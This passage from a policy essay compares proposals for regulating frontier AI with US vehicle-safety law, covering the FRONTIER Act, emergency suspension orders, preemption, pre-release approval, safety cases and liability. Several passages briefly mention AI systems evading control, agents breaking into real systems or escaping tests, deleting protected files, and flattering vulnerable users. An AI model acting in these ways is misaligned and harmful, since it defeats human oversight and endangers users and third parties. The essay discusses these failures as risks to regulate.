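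But a verdict on benefits and risks is much less precise than a reading from a crash-test dummy. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 100,000 deaths. That averages to 100 deaths, or $610 million at the $6.1 million per life that NHTSA used for its rear-view camera rule. A model with $1 billion in benefits would pass this simple test. But the bill does not prescribe such a calculation, and a verifier could reasonably give more weight to a disaster, so two verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

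A developer that can choose its verifier has an incentive to find a lenient one. Commerce could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved were inadequately protected, but perhaps only after the harm had occurred. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection may persuade firms to enter a risky business, but it removes one of their usual reasons to be careful.

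The regulator itself would have limited power to investigate. It could read the verifiers' full reports and order the largest developers to obtain extra assessments, for example to check a remedy. The bill does not let it subpoena records or inspect a company directly, so after an incident it could learn less about a smaller frontier developer than NHTSA can about a car manufacturer.

### An emergency order is not quite a recall

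The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending danger of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model would have to contribute to the incident by helping with a weapon, by acting without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

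A provisional order could take effect immediately and last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and reach a decision. To continue the suspension, the Secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings.

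This improves on the June 2026 process. Each order would have to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the restriction and identify a fix if one existed. The government would also have to show the developer its evidence and prove that it was adequate. Commerce's letter to Anthropic met none of these requirements.

The procedure would still be slow for a company whose main product was off the market. Anthropic's suspension lasted 18 days, so it could have ended before the bill required a decision on a hearing. A developer could ask the Secretary to lift the order and get an answer within 14 days. Except on constitutional grounds, though, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. Even then, a judge could overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, whereas in a disputed car recall the court hears the evidence afresh.

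The bill would also make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not prevent another letter like the one in June, which cited military-intelligence uses. Officials could give a similar reason, and the developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of their actual reason.

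The order would also cover fine-tuned versions of a suspended model and later models trained largely on its outputs, which addresses faults that pass from one model to another. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them. Someone who had independently downloaded the weights would probably be free to keep using them.

The emergency power differs from a vehicle recall most in its high threshold. Under *Pitman Arms*, a recall does not require any injuries. The GPT-4o update could have endangered many vulnerable people one at a time without threatening 50 in a single incident. The emergency power would not cover a fault like that, and the bill contains no ordinary recall power for dangers below the threshold.

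### Federal override and the right to sue

The 1966 Act overrides conflicting state standards only where a federal standard is in force, and a state can still set stricter requirements for vehicles it buys for its own use. A separate clause preserves injury suits: complying with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law, the judge-made law behind most such suits. The two provisions can conflict, because a jury that holds a manufacturer liable for leaving out a safety feature is in effect requiring that feature.

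The Supreme Court faced this conflict in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000). Alexis Geier, who was injured in a 1987 Honda Accord, argued that the car was defective because it had no airbag. At the time, Standard 208 required automatic protection in only some new cars and let manufacturers choose the device. The court blocked the suit by five votes to four because the government had deliberately sought a gradual introduction and a mixture of devices, and a duty to install airbags in every car would have frustrated that plan. The clause preserving lawsuits did not protect a claim that conflicted with a federal objective.

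*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) limited the effect of that ruling. Thanh Williamson died in a crash while wearing a lap belt in a rear inner seat, and her family argued that Mazda should have installed a lap and shoulder belt there. Standard 208 allowed either type. The court unanimously let the suit proceed, because the government had given manufacturers the choice mainly for reasons of cost and was not trying to preserve a mix of belt types. Whether a federal standard that permits an option protects a company that chooses it therefore depends partly on why the government permitted it.

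The FRONTIER Act has no clause stating that compliance is no defence in an injury suit. It does preserve generally applicable state laws that do not target AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence and product liability. Its immunity for verifiers suggests that Congress did not mean to give developers the same protection. But a developer could still cite *Geier* and argue that Congress wanted companies to set their own risk thresholds under expert supervision, without juries second-guessing them. An injured person would reply, as in *Williamson*, that the bill lets companies choose their thresholds but does not make that choice a federal goal. Adding the car statute's sentence that compliance is no defence would make the injured person's argument much stronger. A liability law written specifically for AI, such as the Future of Life Institute's model bill, would be more exposed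 to preemption if it also imposed duties on audits or disclosure.

The bill would override state regulation on three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the override's targets. But the bill's text bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that its existing law is not new.

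This is nearly the reverse of the car statute. NHTSA's standards stop states from setting different performance requirements. The FRONTIER Act would apparently let a state limit how often a model gives harmful answers. But the state could not make the developer disclose its test results or submit to an audit, which would make the limit hard to enforce.

The override would take effect immediately, but regulators would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety plans, and developers would have at least a year to publish their plans. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its requirements months before the federal ones began. The override would also remain if a court struck down the federal duties, since no clause makes one depend on the other. Car law avoids both problems because its override applies only when a federal standard is in effect.

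The June draft was broader in scope and would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). LawAI, a legal research organisation, called that draft the best federal attempt so far but opposed passing it without a narrower override and stronger federal powers. The July bill came closer on both points, although its override has no expiry date. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, still objects to the override and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. The bill does have a confidential channel that employees could use to report critical incidents, but it would not protect them from dismissal for doing so. SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic dangers.

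The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and it will lapse if it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, but *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026) notes that any AI law would have to survive a veto by a president who prefers light regulation. The White House also wants broader preemption of state law. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House holds that states should not regulate AI development at all but should keep general laws against fraud and harm to children.

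### Companion chatbots and ordinary harm

Most of these rules focus on disasters, but in 2026 the law professor Gaia Bernstein proposed recalls for a more ordinary danger: harmful companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners. In some respects, car-style regulation suits these chatbots better than it suits frontier models. A companion chatbot has a narrower purpose, its operator usually knows who its users are, and a regulator can compare how it and competing products respond to vulnerable people.

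A separate California law, SB 243, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. It also lets injured users sue, but it does not create a recall power. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to protect children from AI, so a state could probably create a recall power for AI products that minors use.

Such a power should not always mean switching the chatbot off, because users who depend on a companion may be distressed when it disappears, as some were when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o. For many faults, a regulator could instead order the operator to change the chatbot's behaviour, keep children out until the change is ready and tell existing users what was wrong. It could reserve immediate withdrawal for products that encourage serious harm.

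### The missing parts

No AI law discussed here contains a performance standard as the 1966 Act uses the term. Industry-run standards bodies may eventually supply tests, but a legislature would still have to decide who sets the limit.

Unlike car manufacturers, AI developers also have no general duty to remedy defects that fall short of a catastrophe. The European Commission might use Article 93 of the EU AI Act in some of these cases, but the Act does not give customers a right to a working replacement.

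These laws also do not require a developer to report whether a remedy worked, so a regulator would not routinely learn how often a fault recurred after the fix.

The United States also lacks an AI regulator with a secure legal basis. CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tested Fable 5's safeguards, exists by administrative decision. The House Science Committee approved a bill in June that would write the office into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would put a new Commerce official in charge of its reports and verifiers but provides no general funding for the work.

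## When is it enough to act after release?

NHTSA deals with many dangers only after the cars are on the road. This is reasonable if failures are found early and do limited harm before then. Most car defects meet both conditions, because one failure can hurt only the people in or near one vehicle. Even Takata's inflators killed people in separate crashes over many years, and each crash was a chance to find the fault. Some AI failures could do far more damage the first time they happen.

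### A rough calculation

A simple formula gives the harm to expect from a fault before the developer fixes it:

Expected harm before remedy = daily uses × failure probability × harm per failure × days until the fix

The numbers below are invented to illustrate two kinds of failure. A minor failure could be a coding assistant deleting a file that the customer then has to restore, and a disastrous one could be an AI giving practical help with an attack on a power grid.

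| | Common minor failure | Rare disastrous failure |
|---|---|---|
| Daily uses | 100 million | 100 million |
| Failure probability per use | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| Average number of failures | 1,000 a day | 1 every 100 days |
| Harm per failure | $20 | $10 billion |
| Days until someone notices | 1 | 100 |
| Further days until the fix | 9 | 9 |
| Expected harm before remedy | $200,000 | $10.9 billion |

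The minor fault produces a thousand failures on its first day, enough for the developer to notice a pattern. Nobody notices the disastrous fault until it causes its first disaster, which costs $10 billion. If that failure were ten times rarer, the first one would still cost $10 billion, but the developer might retire the model before it happened. At that lower rate, a model in service for a year would have about a 31% chance of causing at least one such disaster.

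Developers can update a hosted model much faster than manufacturers can repair cars, but the speed helps mainly with ordinary faults. Cutting the repair time from nine days to one would reduce the expected harm from the minor fault by 80%, to $40,000, but would reduce that from the disastrous fault by only 7%, to $10.1 billion.

The calculation is too pessimistic if smaller incidents give a warning first. The 2026 break-ins were such warnings and did limited damage. But warnings help only if someone acts on them, and OpenAI had early signs of trouble before the Hugging Face attack.

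In other ways the calculation is too optimistic. It assumes that failures happen independently, but an attacker who finds a working jailbreak can repeat and share it. It also assumes that a fix exists, but a developer cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Some failures may also be hard to detect. *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*, a National Academies report, warned that faults in car electronics do not always leave a physical trace. If someone uses a downloaded model to plan an attack, the only record may be on the attacker's own computer.

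### Approval before release

Prior approval is the most direct way to deal with a fault that would do too much harm if it were first discovered in use. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called for a system like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs for medicines. According to *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (IT之家, a Chinese technology site, 2026), Hinton said that convincing the FDA takes around a billion dollars of work, and that AI companies should face at least a similar requirement. He guessed that the situation could become much worse within a year or two.

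Approval also changes who has to produce the evidence. NHTSA has to show that a car already on sale is defective, whereas a drug company has to show that its product is safe and works before it can be approved. The AI Now Institute (2024), a research group that studies the AI industry's power, cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. In another report, the institute (2024) argues that a regulator has most influence before a product goes on sale, because the company most needs its cooperation then.

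In August 2026, the think tank Third Way made a more specific proposal, a mandatory review before release. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) argues that this would be more predictable than the June order against Fable 5, which followed a single report of a jailbreak. Licensed private auditors or CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, could carry out the review. Decisions to block a model would have time limits, and organisations that defend critical infrastructure would get new models first. Sexton lists cars among the products that the United States vets before sale, but manufacturers certify their own cars.

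Sexton acknowledges that requiring approval before release has drawbacks. Developers release new models every few months, while FDA approval can take years, and a president could use the power over releases to punish a company. CAISI's budget is $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, but even that would buy little if every update needed approval.

Aircraft regulation shows how much work a thorough review before release takes. A manufacturer must present a plan for proving a new aircraft safe, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve that plan before development moves to the next phase. According to the National Academies, the FAA issued only a handful of certificates for new types each year but needed more than two dozen offices of engineers, inspectors and test pilots. It also relied on manufacturers' own senior engineers for many detailed checks. There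 are few enough frontier models for a similar approach, but their developers change them far more often than Boeing redesigns an aircraft, so a law would have to specify which changes need a new review.

*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, American Enterprise Institute, May 2026) gives the main case against approval. Lyons argued that a drug has fixed chemical properties and measurable risks, while a model can fail in ways nobody has thought to test. A certificate would therefore create a false sense of security, a danger that Stanovsky and colleagues also see in benchmarks. Lyons added that approval could protect large companies from competition, because they can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than start-ups.

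The uncertainty Lyons describes is a good argument against certifying a model as safe in general, but a weaker one against reviewing it for a few severe hazards. A developer would need about 30 billion trials without a failure to show that the failure rate in the table was no higher than one in 10 billion. But a reviewer can often switch off the model's safeguards and test whether it has the dangerous ability at all. If it cannot help with a biological weapon even then, the reviewer does not need to know how often the safeguards would fail. If it can, the developer has to show why the safeguards are good enough or limit who may use the model.

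Anthropic proposed a narrower system of this kind on 10 June 2026, when it asked Congress to require independent testing and to let the government block or delay models that pose catastrophic risks. Quartz (2026) reports that the plan covers biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI and the use of AI to speed up its own development. It would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, which largely addresses the concern about start-ups.

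OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in the plan could not block a release, and that most of the institutions the plan depends on did not yet exist.

Another objection is constitutional. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval for a tool that generates speech looks like a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. American courts are very suspicious of such bans. A review limited to weapons and cyberattacks should be easier to defend than one that also judged a model's opinions or manner.

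### What delay costs

People also lose the benefits of a product while they wait for it. R Street's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, an opinion piece by Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, bases this argument on the failure of two bills in Congress in 2017 that would have helped companies put driverless cars on the road. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer accept that the bills would not have saved all of them, but they call the avoidable deaths an "invisible graveyard" because nobody can identify the people an earlier rollout would have saved.

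The principle is sound, but the example supports it less than they suggest. The safety record that now favours driverless cars did not exist in 2017, and a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona the following year. Some states allowed driverless cars without a federal law, so the technology's limits and cost must explain part of the slow rollout. Delaying regulation can also kill people, as the long delay in requiring airbags probably did.

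For AI, the cost of a review is the extra benefit the new model would have brought each day, multiplied by the number of days it is delayed. Suppose a new model is worth $10 million a day more to society than the one it replaces. A 30-day review then costs $300 million. Preventing the disastrous fault in the table would save $10.9 billion, so the review is worthwhile if it has at least a 2.8% chance of preventing it. For the minor fault, even a review certain to prevent it would save only $200,000.

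These figures are also invented, but they support short reviews for severe hazards and no review for ordinary ones. Waiting would do much more harm if a model had just learned to diagnose a common fatal disease, so a regulator should be able to let some users have it early. Drug regulators already allow some patients to use unapproved medicines.

### Making developers manage the risk

An approval system needs a list of hazards to test for. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for regulators to list most of its risks. They recommend management-based regulation, which requires each company to identify its own risks, write procedures to control them, check whether the procedures work and revise them. The regulator or an outside auditor can inspect the plan and the records.

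In Coglianese and Crum's metaphor of a leash, someone has to keep holding it. They apply this to the Arizona crash, in which the car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the collision but could not classify her, and the human supervisor was allegedly watching television. They suggest that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more testing at night. Nobody can know whether it would have, but no existing performance standard would have tested the software at all.

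There is some evidence that this kind of regulation works. Toxic air pollution fell in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after regulators required food companies to analyse and control their hazards. Researchers could judge those plans by measuring emissions and counting illnesses, but nobody can check a plan for preventing an AI catastrophe that way, because years without one may reflect luck. A company can also ignore an impressive plan, or exactly follow one that is too weak.

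A safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, can make such a plan easier to challenge. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) considers how developers could use safety cases. For example, a developer might claim that a model will not give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. It could support this claim with tests showing that the model lacks the knowledge, or with evidence that filters block dangerous answers and that the developer can detect repeated attacks. A reviewer can then look for the weakest step in the argument.

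The method suits a technology without standard tests because each developer can use the evidence that fits its model. But the developer also chooses the argument and has a strong incentive to make it persuasive. GM's engineers made a mistaken argument for treating the ignition switch as an inconvenience to customers. A safety case therefore needs an expert reviewer with access to the underlying evidence.

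A safety case should also state what would prove it wrong. If it assumes that filters stop 99.9% of attacks and the developer's logs later show 98%, twenty times as many attacks are getting through as the case assumed. The law could require the developer to tell the regulator and restrict the model until it has fixed the filters or corrected the argument. The safety case would then give the regulator a specific reason to open a defect investigation before anyone was hurt.

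Coglianese and Crum accept that regulators can combine safety plans with specific rules where a risk is well understood. Their example is a rule that a chatbot must refer users to a crisis line if they ask about harming themselves. A regulator can test whether the chatbot does this without judging the company's whole management system.

### Regulating the developer

To require either approval or safety plans, lawmakers must decide whom the law covers. Many laws base this on the computing power used to train a model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, consider this a poor guide to danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performed better when it had more time to work through a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the training-compute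 threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month.

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the law to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research or computing. The duties would cover everything these companies do, including models they never release and their defences against sabotage by their own staff. The Hugging Face attack a year later, carried out mostly by an unreleased model, strengthened their case.

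A spending threshold can miss a smaller company that cheaply fine-tunes a powerful open-weight model or trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The law could cover such a company, regardless of its spending, if it released a model that showed dangerous abilities in testing. A careful company can also produce a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not rule out requirements for particular models. A recall would need such requirements, because the regulator has to name the version that developers must repair or withdraw.

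### Private and industry-run bodies

A government agency may struggle to hire the specialists it needs. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers. A developer that chose to join and met a body's standard of care would be protected from some injury lawsuits when customers misused its models. The bodies would compete, so the government could compare different methods of oversight without choosing one in advance.

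Competition might also lead developers to the least demanding certifier, though Ball includes safeguards against this. The legal protection also reduces the threat of lawsuits, which is one reason for developers to guard against misuse by attackers, and such misuse is often foreseeable. A voluntary system could also miss the most reckless developer, which might rather risk being sued than be inspected.

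Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers a single testing body. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, proposes one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which US brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The body would update its tests about every three months and keep some of them secret from developers.

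This plan deals well with slow government rulemaking, and it delays the power to block models until some evidence shows that the tests work. But a serious hazard could appear during the voluntary stage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts the plan with one from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants a federal agency able to block releases from the first day. OpenAI's Sam Altman favours a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

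Industry funding is the most obvious weakness of a body like FINRA. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares such a body to the credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis after taking fees from the companies whose products they rated. The paper recommends that no industry money go towards deciding what counts as safe, though companies could pay for shared testing equipment. It also recommends that the body have guaranteed access to models. That access would create another risk, since a single body holding unreleased models from every leading developer would be an attractive target for spies.

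Government control brings the opposite danger. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 left the president in control of every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. Under a Treasury plan, a body like FINRA would still report to an official the president could dismiss. Gadinis therefore prefers an independent board, like those that write accounting rules, with outside auditors checking that companies follow its standards.

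Such a board could write tests, but someone with legal power would still have to stop a company that failed them. Car law offers another protection against political pressure. NHTSA's head also answers to the president, but the agency must prove its case in court if a manufacturer refuses a recall. An AI regulator could have the same burden after release. Before release, the law could give a developer the right to a quick decision, the reasons for it, and an appeal to a judge.

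### Lawsuits

Liability does not require a list of hazards or an approval, because people can sue over a harm that nobody predicted. For example, if an AI agent broke into a company's systems, the company could sue the developer even if no regulator had listed that hazard. The case could help establish what care a developer owes to outsiders while still testing a model. Ball's proposed protection would probably not block the suit if no customer had misused the model.

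Lyons argues that lawsuits gradually reveal which design choices cause injury, and that companies can use that experience to develop better standards. Lyons also points out that Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 without a government order. But one cautious decision is weak evidence that every developer will do the same under commercial pressure. In the following months, AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into real systems during tests.

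The threat of a lawsuit works best when a company can pay for the harm it causes. Each minor failure in the table costs $20, and a developer could compensate every customer. But a developer worth $50 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can pay at most a tenth of it, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the rest. Compulsory insurance would help with moderately large harms, but insurers would probably refuse to cover the largest. Courts also cannot compensate people who have died, and when an attacker is involved, it can be hard to prove that the model caused the harm.

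### Which rules fit together

These approaches suit different risks, so a law could use several of them:

| Risk | Example | Main form of control |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent failures with limited harm | A chatbot that flatters vulnerable users | Reports, defect investigations and recalls |
| Failures that a repeatable test can measure | An agent that deletes protected files | A performance standard, with the developer certifying its own model |
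| A disastrous ability that tests can detect | Serious help with biological weapons | Approval before release |
| Danger during development | Agents that escape from a test | An audited safety plan covering the whole company |
| Harm that nobody anticipated | A new kind of fraud | Liability, then a new standard if the harm recurs |

Requiring approval before release for a few severe hazards works well alongside defect powers for everything else. The FDA already combines the two for the most safety-critical medical devices, which it must approve before sale and whose manufacturers must report harm afterwards. The National Academies also describe a network the FDA set up of about 350 hospitals and other facilities that report problems, including near misses. An AI regulator could set up a similar network of companies that use models heavily, which would give it a source of evidence besides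 the developers.

Approval should not protect a model from a later recall, because reviewers will miss some faults and attackers will find new methods. Approval should not end the developer's liability either, or the developer would have less reason to look for problems after passing the review. A regulator could let developers make routine updates without a new review, as long as they repeat the tests for dangerous abilities and report the results.

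Open-weight models need the strictest review before release because recalls work poorly for them. That review needs to include attempts to restore dangerous abilities through fine-tuning. A hosted model with the same abilities could go first to a small group of trusted users, while the developer watched for attacks and could still withdraw it.

Controls that start at release would miss some hazards. Anthropic's list includes using AI to speed up AI development, which a company can do for months with a model it never sells. Inspections of the developer would have to cover this risk, and the regulator would need legal power to stop a dangerous internal project.

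The regulator should also be able to move hazards between these categories. If a safeguard has proved effective against a particular kind of attack over several generations of models, the regulator could replace the approval requirement for that hazard with a published standard. If defect reports reveal an ability that could kill many people at once, the regulator could require approval for the next model with that ability.
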